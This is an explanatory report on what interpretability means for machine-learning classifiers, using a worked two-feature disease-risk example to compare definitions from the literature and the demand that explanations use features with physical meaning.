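# What interpretability means for machine-learning classifiers, and whether explanations need physically meaningful features

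## What does a classifier compute, and what can an explanation of it show?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of several classes. Banks use classifiers to predict which loan applicants will repay, email programs use them to catch spam, and hospitals use them to flag patients at risk of a disease. In machine learning, a computer derives the classifier from data, and the result can be so complicated that not even its developers can follow how it gets from an input to a class. Interpretability is, roughly, how well a person can understand a classifier, but researchers disagree about how to define it more precisely. Some judge a classifier by how simple its form is, and others by whether a user can predict its output. A stricter view is that explanations must use quantities with physical meaning, such as age in years or blood pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). To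 judge between these views, we need to know something about what a classifier computes and what an explanation of it can contain.

### A risk classifier with two features

An invented example, small enough to work by hand, will do for most of this. It estimates whether a patient has a certain disease from two features. A feature is one variable that a classifier takes as input or computes on the way to its output; the PHG Foundation (2024), a British health-policy think tank, gives a patient's height or weight as features for predicting stroke risk. Here the features are age and systolic blood pressure, which is the pressure in the arteries as the heart contracts:

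score = −8.4 + 0.08 × age in years + 0.03 × systolic pressure in mmHg

The numbers 0.08 and 0.03 are weights. Each weight is how much the score rises when its feature increases by one unit, so the score rises by 0.08 per year and 0.03 per mmHg. The constant −8.4 lowers every patient's score by the same amount.

These three numbers come from training. *Classify* (Gerbing, 2026) describes training as building a prediction model from examples, which are rows of data that hold the values of the features and the known outcome. For the risk classifier, each row would hold a past patient's age, pressure and whether the disease was present. The training procedure searches for the constant and weights that make the predictions best fit those records.

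Now take a patient aged 60 with a pressure of 150 mmHg. The score is −8.4 + 4.8 + 4.5 = 0.9. A score can be any number, positive or negative, so one more step turns it into a probability. That step is the logistic function:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where e ≈ 2.718

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Large positive scores bring the probability close to 1 and large negative scores bring it close to 0, but it never reaches either, according to *Logistic regression*, a page of Google's machine-learning course. The patient's score of 0.9 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.9)), or about 0.71. A classifier of this form is a logistic regression, one of the oldest and most common kinds in medicine.

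The score is the log-odds of disease. If the probability of disease is 0.71, the odds are 0.71 to 0.29, or about 2.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds is about 0.9, which is the score. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable* stresses that the weights have their natural interpretation in log-odds, while the output is a probability. Ten more years of age always add 0.8 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The change in probability depends on where the patient starts. Ten more years move someone at 0.38 to 0.57, but someone at 0.95 only to 0.98.

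To turn a probability into a decision, the classifier needs a decision threshold, a probability above which it assigns the patient to the "high risk" class. The same patient, with the same score, is high risk at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* warns against choosing 0.5 by habit when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when one class is rare. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a medical example from which we can derive the right threshold. A doctor must decide whether to order an invasive biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a needless biopsy is worth 0, and doing nothing is worth some amount ε in between. The expected worth of the biopsy then equals the probability of disease, so the doctor should order it whenever that probability exceeds ε. This threshold comes from how people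 value the outcomes, so examining the classifier's weights won't reveal it.

### What a tree or a neural network puts in place of the formula

A decision tree uses a hierarchy of conditions instead of weights. Google's *Decision trees* describes prediction as routing a case from the root, the condition at the top, down to a leaf that holds the answer. A tree for the same disease might have "age at least 55" at the root. Patients under 55 go straight to a leaf marked low risk. The others go to a second condition, "pressure at least 140 mmHg", which separates high risk from low. The 60-year-old patient with a pressure of 150 mmHg meets both conditions, so the tree predicts high risk.

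This is easy to follow, but it is a different function from the formula. The tree classifies a 54-year-old with a pressure of 200 mmHg as low risk, while the formula gives that person a probability of about 0.87. In the tree, pressures of 141 and 200 also lead to the same result. Developers often get better predictions from a random forest, which averages many trees, but then there is no single path to follow.

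A neural network passes the features through layers of arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. One unit in a network for the risk example might compute 0.05 × age + 0.02 × pressure − 5. For the patient that comes to 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, but it is hard to say what this value represents. Later layers combine many such values into the final score. Each step is simple and can be inspected, but no one can follow them all, because a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook on interpretable machine learning. Secrecy is therefore seldom the problem, since a person can see every weight and still not understand the network.

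### Whole classifiers and single decisions

An explanation is what we give a person to help them understand a whole classifier or one of its decisions. Researchers call the first kind "global" and the second "local". The full formula is a global explanation of the risk classifier because it covers every possible patient. "You are over 55 and your pressure is over 140" is a local explanation of one of the tree's decisions.

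What we know about a classifier as a whole may not hold for a single case, and vice versa. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observed in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature can matter a great deal overall and not at all in a given case, or the reverse. In the small tree, blood pressure is one of only two features, yet it makes no difference for a patient of 40.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. If a classifier is simple, one can read its formula or tree directly. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Large forests and networks are too complex to read this way, so people use post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after training. Many of these procedures ignore the inside of the classifier and only track how its outputs change when the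 inputs are changed. For instance, to find out how much a network depends on blood pressure in general, one can shuffle the pressure readings among the patients and measure how much the errors increase.

Similarly, a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed one decision. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula would have put the 60-year-old patient in the low-risk class at any pressure below 120 mmHg.

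The line between reading a model directly and explaining it post hoc can be blurry. Molnar asks in *Methods Overview* whether logistic regression is interpretable by design, since a reader has to process the weights to get odds, and then do further processing to get effects on probability.

### Feature attribution: LIME and SHAP

Much of the debate concerns feature attributions, a family of post hoc explanations that give each feature a number for its contribution to a single output. The two best-known methods are LIME (Ribeiro et al.) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee).

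LIME approximates the classifier near one case with a simpler model. Suppose the risk classifier were a neural network. In outline, LIME would alter the real patient's data to create many imaginary patients, run the network on each, and fit a short linear formula to the results, giving the most importance to patients who closely resemble the real one. It would balance how closely the formula matches the network's outputs near the real patient against how simple the formula is. The formula's weights are the explanation; in Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

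To test whether such explanations were faithful to what the classifier computed, they trained simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any one case. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is encouraging, but the test requires knowing which features the classifier used, and we don't know that for the complicated classifiers LIME is meant for.

SHAP starts from three requirements for an attribution. The features' contributions should add up to the difference between the classifier's output and a baseline. An absent feature should have a contribution of zero. If the classifier changes so that the effect of adding a feature increases or stays the same, whichever other features are present, that feature's contribution should not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution meets all three requirements, and that its contributions are Shapley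 values, a game theory solution for dividing a payout among players who earned it together.

If a score is linear and its features are independent of one another, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Suppose the average person is 50 years old and has a blood pressure of 130 mmHg.

| Feature | Patient | Average person | Difference | Weight | Contribution in log-odds |
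|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 years | 50 years | 10 years | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Systolic pressure | 150 mmHg | 130 mmHg | 20 mmHg | 0.03 | 0.6 |

The average person's score is −8.4 + 4.0 + 3.9 = −0.5, a probability of about 0.38. The patient's score is 0.9, which is 1.4 higher, and the two contributions add up to that difference.

When contributions are measured in probability, they depend on the order in which the features are changed. If we start from the average person and change age first, age adds 0.20 to the probability and pressure then adds 0.14. If we change pressure first, it adds 0.15 and age then adds 0.19. The Shapley method averages each feature's contribution over the possible orders, which gives about 0.19 for age and 0.14 for pressure. Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so with many features, software usually estimates the values from a sample.

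These contributions depend on the comparison. Compared with a typical 70-year-old with a pressure of 130 mmHg, the same patient's age contributes −0.8, because the patient is only 60. Molnar's *Shapley Values* gives an example in which a classifier predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements. One bird's bill length contributed most to the output when the bird was compared with all the penguins in the data, but its body weight contributed most when it was compared with its own species. A contribution also doesn't predict how the score would change if the feature changed. Age contributes −0.8 for a 40-year-old patient compared with the average person, who is 50, yet growing older would still raise that patient's score.

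### Why people want explanations

Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an ideally rational decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it contains no new information about the case. But people do not extract all the information in the features, and an explanation may help them extract more. Whether it does depends on what they are trying to do.

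Developers want to find faults in their classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten trusted the classifier at first, and three still did after seeing explanations that highlighted the image regions behind its predictions. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. This result is a best case, because the fault was planted and the students knew what sort of thing to look for, but a classifier with this kind of fault can still have high measured accuracy.

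People who act on predictions want to check them against what they know. In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar describes officials who must use a water supply forecast to decide on drought measures, and who might investigate it further if its explanation conflicted with their knowledge of the region. He also retells a well-known hospital case in which researchers found, because they could read the classifier, that it linked asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma had been treated earlier and more aggressively, but using it to decide who needs care would be dangerous.

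*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets out a position on which checking a classifier does not require explanations, because its track record alone establishes its reliability, however opaque it is. The paper adds that ordinary people subject to a decision cannot be expected to evaluate reliability, since that takes statistical expertise, and that developers and the deciding authority are responsible for demonstrating it.

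Such a person may instead want grounds to contest the decision, or a way to get a different one. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a rejected loan applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features, when $200 more income would have been enough for approval. Telling the applicant about the $200 would be more useful, but this kind of explanation also lets the lender choose which changes to mention. In another of the paper's examples, the lender tells a woman to raise her income, lengthen her job tenure and ask for a smaller loan, but does not tell her that the system would have approved her if she had been a man.

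Finally, scientists want to learn about the world, but an explanation of a classifier may describe only the classifier. Martens and colleagues distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not credit-worthy?" Similarly, the risk classifier's weight of 0.03 per mmHg does not establish that lowering a patient's blood pressure would prevent the disease.

*GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, concludes that neither a transparent classifier nor a plausible post hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need. An auditor looking for a forbidden feature has to see everything the classifier uses, while the loan applicant needs a single dollar amount.

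## What have researchers meant by “interpretable”?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers claimed interpretability without defining it, and that authors who did explain the term meant different things by it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. Much of the disagreement is about whether one can judge a classifier's interpretability by examining the classifier alone, or also has to know who will use it, how well they do with it, or what they want it for.

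### The form of the classifier

Lipton separates three properties that people may mean when they call a classifier transparent. One is simulatability, meaning that a person can take an input and the classifier's parameters (the numbers learned in training, such as weights) and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The two-feature risk formula qualifies, since it takes two multiplications, two additions and one use of the logistic function. A formula with 10,000 features does not, even though it is also linear. Lipton concludes that linear formulas, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, because a large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

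It is unclear whether a person must be able to follow a whole decision tree or only the steps behind one prediction. In a tree with ten levels of conditions, classifying a patient involves checking only ten, but the whole tree can contain 1,023. Someone could quickly trace any one prediction without ever understanding the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the classifier's total size and the other on the length of a single calculation.

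Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a condition in a decision tree might test whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, which any doctor can understand. This requirement excludes classifiers with anonymous or heavily processed features, however few they use. Lipton warns against relying on decomposability too much, because the meaning of a weight can depend on which other features are included. In a linear classifier of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

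Algorithmic transparency is about training. For a linear classifier, training provably converges on a unique solution, even with unseen data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. But a linear classifier often needs elaborately processed features to match a network's accuracy, while the network can work from raw data that people recognise. Choosing between them may therefore mean giving up either decomposability or algorithmic transparency.

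Later authors adopted these terms but changed their meanings. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, nest the properties, so that every simulatable classifier is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. Anyone can compute a short formula in "x17" and "x203" without knowing what either stands for, so the formula is simulatable but not decomposable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* defines algorithmic transparency as the openness of the mathematical process from input to output, and doesn't mention training. Taken literally, this definition would include almost any neural network with public weights, even though such classifiers fail Lipton's version.

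Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also ties interpretability to a classifier's form but denies that one definition can serve every field. She says that people have usually constrained the form of an interpretable classifier so that it is useful to someone or obeys what they know about the domain. For example, they might require that predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises, or that the classifier obeys a physical law. For tabular data, she often favours sparsity (using few features or rules), arguing that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

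Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write this idea as a training problem:

minimise (average loss + C × interpretability penalty), subject to interpretability constraints

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and C sets how much accuracy to trade for a lower penalty. If the loss is the share of patients misclassified, the penalty is the number of features, and C is 0.01, then a third feature is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point. The penalty has to suit the data. Rudin and colleagues point out that few people would find an image classifier more interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

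Rudin's definition excludes black boxes, which she defines as functions that are too complicated for anyone to understand or that a company keeps secret. A secret formula with two features is therefore a black box to the public, although it would be simulatable to anyone who obtained it. Her definition also allows for degrees. If developers force a large neural network to raise its risk estimate whenever blood pressure rises, they have constrained its form a little, but still no one can work through it by hand. A constraint also doesn't guarantee readable features. A classifier can satisfy the rule "risk never falls as x17 rises" whether or not anyone knows what x17 is, so physical constraints in Rudin's sense differ from the physical-meaning criterion.

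### What a person can predict

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". By this definition, a classifier whose outputs keep surprising its users is not interpretable, even if they can inspect how it works.

A model can be interpretable in this sense without being simulatable in Lipton's, or the reverse. Most people can predict how a good neural network will classify a clearly handwritten 7, because they can read the digit themselves, but none of them could carry out the network's calculations. Someone with a calculator might be able to work through a 40-term formula but have no idea what the answer will be until the end.

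Kim and colleagues tried out their definition in a pilot study with four participants. In each question, participants saw an image of an animal and had to assign it to one of six related groups, such as red fox or kit fox. To explain the groups, the researchers showed either prototypes (typical examples), prototypes with "criticisms" (unusual examples the prototypes do not cover), randomly selected images, or all the images.

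| Examples shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Participants were most accurate with prototypes and criticisms but fastest with prototypes alone. The definition includes both accuracy and efficiency, but no rule for choosing between methods when one is more accurate and the other is faster. The results are also very uncertain. Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club slides titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, raised the small number of participants as a concern. Because participants were guessing an animal's true group, the study measured how well examples convey a category, which differs somewhat from how well people can predict a classifier that sometimes gets the category wrong.

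### What a person understands

The most widely repeated definition is broader. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) starts from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". A formula, a tree, a LIME explanation or a well-chosen example could all qualify, but an accurate explanation in log-odds would not if the reader had never heard of log-odds.

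Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that researchers were largely relying on the idea that you know interpretability when you see it. They asked how anyone could compare a classifier that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes. To address this, they proposed several levels of testing, most of them with human participants.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, adopted the definition and noted its unstated assumption that the understandable terms need no further explanation. Whether that holds depends on the reader. A nurse needs no explanation of "systolic pressure", but a patient may. Guidotti and colleagues also found that some of the papers they surveyed measured how hard a classifier is to understand by its size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. This can rank classifiers wrongly, because experts in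 a field may prefer a larger, more detailed classifier to a small one that gives them little information.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) defines interpretability as how well a human could understand a decision in its context, and says that explaining the decision means revealing what caused it. He surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, about how people explain things to each other. He found that people rarely want every cause of an event. They pick one or two, and they usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They also find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with them.

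By this standard, a complete calculation can be a poor explanation. One could explain why the risk formula put the 60-year-old patient in the high-risk class by reciting all the arithmetic, which is all that simulatability requires. But if the questioner wanted to know why the patient was not low risk, "because her pressure is 150, and below 120 she would have been low risk" is a better answer. Miller's view would also exclude an explanation that only reports that patients like her are often high risk, since this doesn't identify what caused the classifier's decision.

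### The words an explanation uses

In 1983 the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski proposed a "comprehensibility postulate", which held that the descriptions a computer learns from examples should resemble, in meaning and structure, what a human expert might produce from the same examples. Each component should be a single chunk of information that one can state directly in natural language. A short list of medical rules meets this standard, but the weights of a neural network do not. Read strictly, the postulate also counts against a rule that no expert would have written, such as the one linking asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, even though that rule was worth seeing because it surprised people.

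*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) uses a definition similar to Doshi-Velez and Kim's, and specifies that understandable terms should come from knowledge of the task's domain. For a blood test, those would be the terms doctors use, even if most other people don't know them.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines interpreting a network as mapping something abstract inside it into a domain that people can make sense of, such as images or text. People can't tell what a unit in the network's top layer represents by looking at it, so the paper constructs a prototype, an input that strongly activates the unit. If the unit stands for the class "goose", the prototype would be a picture with goose-like features. Under this definition, a large network can be interpreted even if it doesn't use readable terms itself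 and fails Lipton's simulatability. The method would not help if the inputs were themselves unreadable, because the prototype would then be a row of unexplained numbers.

These standards can be applied to an invented rule: "if x17 is above 0.42 and x203 is below −1.1, predict disease." It is about as sparse as a classifier can be, and anyone could predict its output every time in seconds. But it gives a doctor nothing to compare with what they know about the disease. If the classifier were instead a list of 5,000 rules about age, blood pressure and smoking, the doctor could read each one but could not follow them all. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses cases like the second to argue that simplicity alone is not enough, because a person cannot work out a decision mentally from a very large number of simple rules.

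Better labels may make the short rule understandable. If x17 is serum sodium, someone only has to write down that name and the unit. But a weighted mixture of 40 measurements may have no name. Definitions that physicists published in 2026 go further than readable names and require quantities with physical meaning.

### What the audience wants to know

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines its subject as the use of machine learning to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. Under this definition, knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem that audience has chosen. In genomics, for instance, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician might each need a different interpretation of the same classifier.

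Murdoch and colleagues set out three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the classifier captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the classifier has learned, which is close to what this report calls faithfulness. Relevancy is whether the result gives the audience the insight they need. They also want results to be stable, and advise against interpreting weights that change when the data change slightly.

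The first criterion separates this account most clearly from the others. A tree with a single condition, "age at least 55", might predict a disease barely better than chance. The tree is simulatable and decomposable, its output is easy to predict, and it uses an ordinary word and a familiar unit. But it would mislead anyone who tried to learn about the disease from it. A random forest that predicted well could be more useful to them if a post hoc method described it accurately. The single-condition tree might still meet the needs of an auditor who wants to know what a hospital's system does rather than what causes the disease.

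### Interpretable or explainable?

Lipton and Murdoch et al. both treat post hoc methods as one route to interpretability. Miller uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. According to *NEWRON* (2021), Barredo Arrieta et al. treat interpretability as a passive feature of a classifier, roughly how well a human can understand its workings, and explainability as an active one, covering whatever people do to reveal them.

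Rudin calls a classifier interpretable only if it provides its own explanation. She contrasts this with "explainable" machine learning, which builds a second model to explain a black box. LIME would therefore help make a neural network interpretable in Lipton's sense but not in hers. She thinks explaining black boxes this way is a mistake in high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment.

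One of Rudin's arguments is about faithfulness. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box completely would be equivalent to it and could be used instead, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matches the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. It can also match the outputs while relying on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after they accounted for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that race is correlated with both, so a formula that uses race can approximate a system that doesn't.

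Her objection doesn't apply to everything ProPublica found. According to Guidotti and colleagues, the journalists also reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. That finding came from comparing scores with outcomes, so it doesn't depend on any explanation of how COMPAS works.

Rudin also argues that explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. In one of her examples, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", because the maps show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. Judges have a similar difficulty with COMPAS, which does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who could read the formula would see this and could adjust for it.

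The complexity of a black box can cause mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, about 73% of forms would. She also reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

People usually accept black boxes because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that they must be. She points out that a chart from DARPA, a US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises but isn't based on data. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, her team found that algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved predictions much more than the choice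 of algorithm did. Rudin and colleagues add that many problems have a large set of classifiers with nearly the same accuracy, and the larger the set, the more likely it is to include interpretable ones.

The grid project is good evidence that interpretable classifiers can compete on tables of meaningful features, but it is less informative about images or sound. Murdoch and colleagues expect that constraining a classifier's form will sometimes reduce its accuracy, and they recommend post hoc methods when the underlying relationship is too complex for a simple classifier. The dispute is partly about definitions. Rudin and colleagues accept that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, especially for very small classifiers, but they deny a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because they don't equate interpretability with sparsity.

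The argument about faithfulness is strongest against explanations meant to substitute for the whole classifier. A narrower explanation can be incomplete and still true. For example, "At any pressure below 120 mmHg, this patient would have been low risk" is correct about the risk formula, though it leaves out nearly everything else. One could establish the same kind of statement about a black box by running it on every pressure in the relevant range. Rudin could answer that such statements leave out too much to support a bail decision, and for many purposes she would be right, but that wouldn't show that they must be false.

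Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, accepts many of Rudin's criticisms but rejects the choice between the two approaches. Reading a classifier does not reveal everything about it, which Leblanc illustrates with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that produce almost the same straight-line formula. The datasets look very different when plotted, and a straight line describes some of them poorly. A reader could not tell from the formula alone which dataset it came from, or immediately see which training examples had the most influence or what change would reverse a decision.

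Leblanc argues that interpretability doesn't guarantee fairness. We might see that a formula leaves out race but not know whether postcode and income carry the same information, so people mostly have to establish fairness with statistics. He also argues that interpretability is subjective, because two people can understand the same classifier differently, and that requiring it can make training harder.

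Leblanc proposes using post hoc methods on classifiers that are already interpretable. This removes one of the worst problems with explaining black boxes, which is that people can check an explanation only against other explanations. If software reports that age added 0.8 to the log-odds of the 60-year-old patient, anyone can confirm it from the classifier's weight for age and the average age. The proposal does not help people who have only a black box, for whom most post hoc methods were designed.

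### How practitioners use the two words

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues asked 15 people who work on language technology what they meant by the two terms. Most worked in industry and the rest at universities, though the paper gives the split as ten to five in one place and nine to six in another. The researchers had contacted 94 experts, so those who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in the subject.

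Seven of the 15 people said that "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable. Ten associated explainability with a model's outputs, particularly why the model made a certain prediction. Ten also associated interpretability with a model's internal workings, and one of them included how training updates the weights. Because seven and ten add up to more than 15, at least two people must have called the terms interchangeable but also given explainability a distinct meaning. Practitioners in industry used the terms more consistently than academic researchers did.

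This majority usage differs from Rudin's. Most of the people interviewed would count studying the layers of a large neural network as work on interpretability, but Rudin would still consider the network a black box unless someone could understand how it reached its predictions. Most participants wanted the field to agree on common definitions, and one data scientist in industry thought this especially important for tools that can affect people's lives.

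## What does it mean for an explanation to have physical meaning?

The physical-meaning criterion requires an explanation to use understandable features that stand for real, preferably measurable, quantities. For example, an explanation could use "age: 60 years" or "systolic pressure: 150 mmHg", but not "x17: 0.42".

Many researchers want something like this, but they ask for different things. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes it a main requirement that the features a model uses to decide must themselves be interpretable. Its running example is a Covid-19 classifier with features such as age, blood pressure and lung capacity. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, also want a model's weights to make physical sense. None of the widely used definitions of interpretability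 mentions units, and the criterion has no single canonical statement. It is a family of related demands, which differ in strength:

- The feature has a readable name, such as "age" instead of "x17".
- The feature stands for a real quantity with a unit, such as an age in years.
- The feature's role in the classifier fits known facts or laws. For example, the estimated risk of heart disease rises with blood pressure.

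### One classifier in three forms

The two-feature risk classifier shows what this criterion adds to simplicity and accuracy. In its original units, the formula is:

score = −8.4 + 0.08 × age in years + 0.03 × systolic pressure in mmHg

Before training, developers often standardise the features, which means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely its values spread). This puts all the features on a similar scale and removes their units. Suppose that the mean age is 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the mean pressure is 130 with a standard deviation of 20. A 60-year-old then has a standardised age of a = (60 − 50) / 10 = 1, and a pressure of 150 becomes p = (150 − 130) / 20 = 1. The same classifier is now:

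score = −0.5 + 0.8a + 0.6p

The weight for age is ten times larger because one unit of a is ten years. The constant, −0.5, is the score of an average person.

A developer can go further and mix the two features:

u = (a + p) / √2 and v = (a − p) / √2

If we plot every patient on a chart with a and p as its axes, u and v are new axes that run along the diagonals. Principal component analysis (PCA), a common method for compressing data, looks for the directions in which the data vary most. For two standardised features that are correlated, it finds exactly these diagonals. In terms of u and v, the classifier is:

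score = −0.5 + 0.99u + 0.141v

All three forms give the 60-year-old patient with a pressure of 150 mmHg the same score.

| Form | Patient's values | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 60 years, 150 mmHg | −8.4 + 4.8 + 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Standardised | a = 1, p = 1 | −0.5 + 0.8 + 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Rotated | u = 1.414, v = 0 | −0.5 + 1.4 + 0 | 0.9 |

Apart from rounding, the forms agree on every other patient too, so they are equally accurate. Each has two features, two weights and a constant, and someone with a calculator would take the same time to work through any of them. If a doctor finds the first form easier to understand, the reason can't be its size or accuracy.

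The standardised form is only slightly harder to use. A doctor who reads "p = 1" can recover 150 mmHg if she knows the mean and standard deviation, and a feature attribution still assigns 0.8 to age and 0.6 to pressure. Some standardised values are already familiar in medicine. Doctors diagnose osteoporosis from a T-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a patient's bone density and the average for healthy young adults.

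The rotated form is much worse. A 60-year-old with a pressure of 150, a 70-year-old with 130 and a 50-year-old with 170 all have u = 1.414, although their scores are 0.9, 1.1 and 0.7. A feature attribution for the first patient would credit u with 1.4 and v with nothing, so the doctor couldn't tell how much is due to age and how much to blood pressure. Counterfactual explanations are also worse. "Below 120 mmHg, she would have been low risk" becomes "u would have to fall from 1.41 to below 0.35 while v rose from 0 to above 1.06." No treatment could lower u without changing v, because that would require making the patient younger as well as lowering her blood pressure.

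Researchers disagree about whether features like u and v are interpretable, because some rate the method that produces the features and others rate the features themselves. Someone can know exactly how to compute u without knowing what it means for a patient's u to be 1.41. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, rate the method. They give PCA five out of five for interpretability, the same as linear regression, because PCA's mathematical framework is clear. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, rate the features, and call them unreadable unless an explanation says which inputs they came from. MIT's course page *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* shows students a decision tree that predicts house prices from such features, and asks whether they can learn anything from it about how the model works.

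### What users need from a feature

Zytek and colleagues argue that models are only as interpretable as their features. They base this on projects in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, healthcare and satellite monitoring. In the child-welfare project, a linear model with more than 400 features gave social workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, and much less from the model or the type of explanation, even though people had selected the features by hand and written them in plain language.

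A review of 106 papers published since 2015 in 19 leading conferences and journals looked at how researchers defined interpretable features. Only 30 of the papers offered any definition or measure, however brief. Seven of those defined interpretable features as ones that people select or design, or that resemble such features. Four defined them by contrast with the internal features of neural networks or PCA, and four considered features more interpretable when they related to abstract concepts. None of these definitions requires features to have units of measurement. Forty-nine papers claimed to produce interpretable features, but only 18 of them gave a concrete definition of one. The search relied on phrases such as "interpretable feature" and "readable feature", so it may have missed papers that used other terms.

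Zytek and colleagues propose replacing the single term with a list of properties, because different users need different ones. These are the properties that matter most for explanations:

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Users know the words or codes | "Mother is missing date of birth", but not "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | The wording is the most natural for users | "The child has no siblings", but not "the child has siblings: false" |
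| Understandable | It refers to a real-world measure that users can reason about | Age, but perhaps not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to believe it is related to the outcome | Horsepower, for predicting a car's top speed |
| Trackable | Users can trace it back to the raw data | A mean heart rate, shown with the original readings |
| Simulatable | Users know enough to recompute it from the raw data | "Total miles travelled per year", but not "yearly miles travelled", which could be a total or a trend |

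"Simulatable" here describes a single feature, but Lipton uses the word for a whole classifier. The list also includes properties that developers care about, such as whether a feature is predictive.

A feature can have some of these properties without the others. Zytek and colleagues give an invented example about predicting a car's top speed, in which colour is understandable but not meaningful, because there is no reason to think it affects speed. Rescaled horsepower is meaningful but no longer understandable. A feature called "x12" may predict speed well and still have none of the properties in the table.

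In the child-welfare project, one feature recorded that parents' dates of birth were missing. Anyone can understand that, but when an expert saw that two missing dates significantly lowered the predicted risk, they commented, "which I can't imagine is protective". The feature was understandable but not meaningful. The pattern may have been real, perhaps because the authorities hold few records on families they have rarely dealt with, and those families tend to be at lower risk. Without a reason of that kind, the expert could not judge whether the model was right to use the feature.

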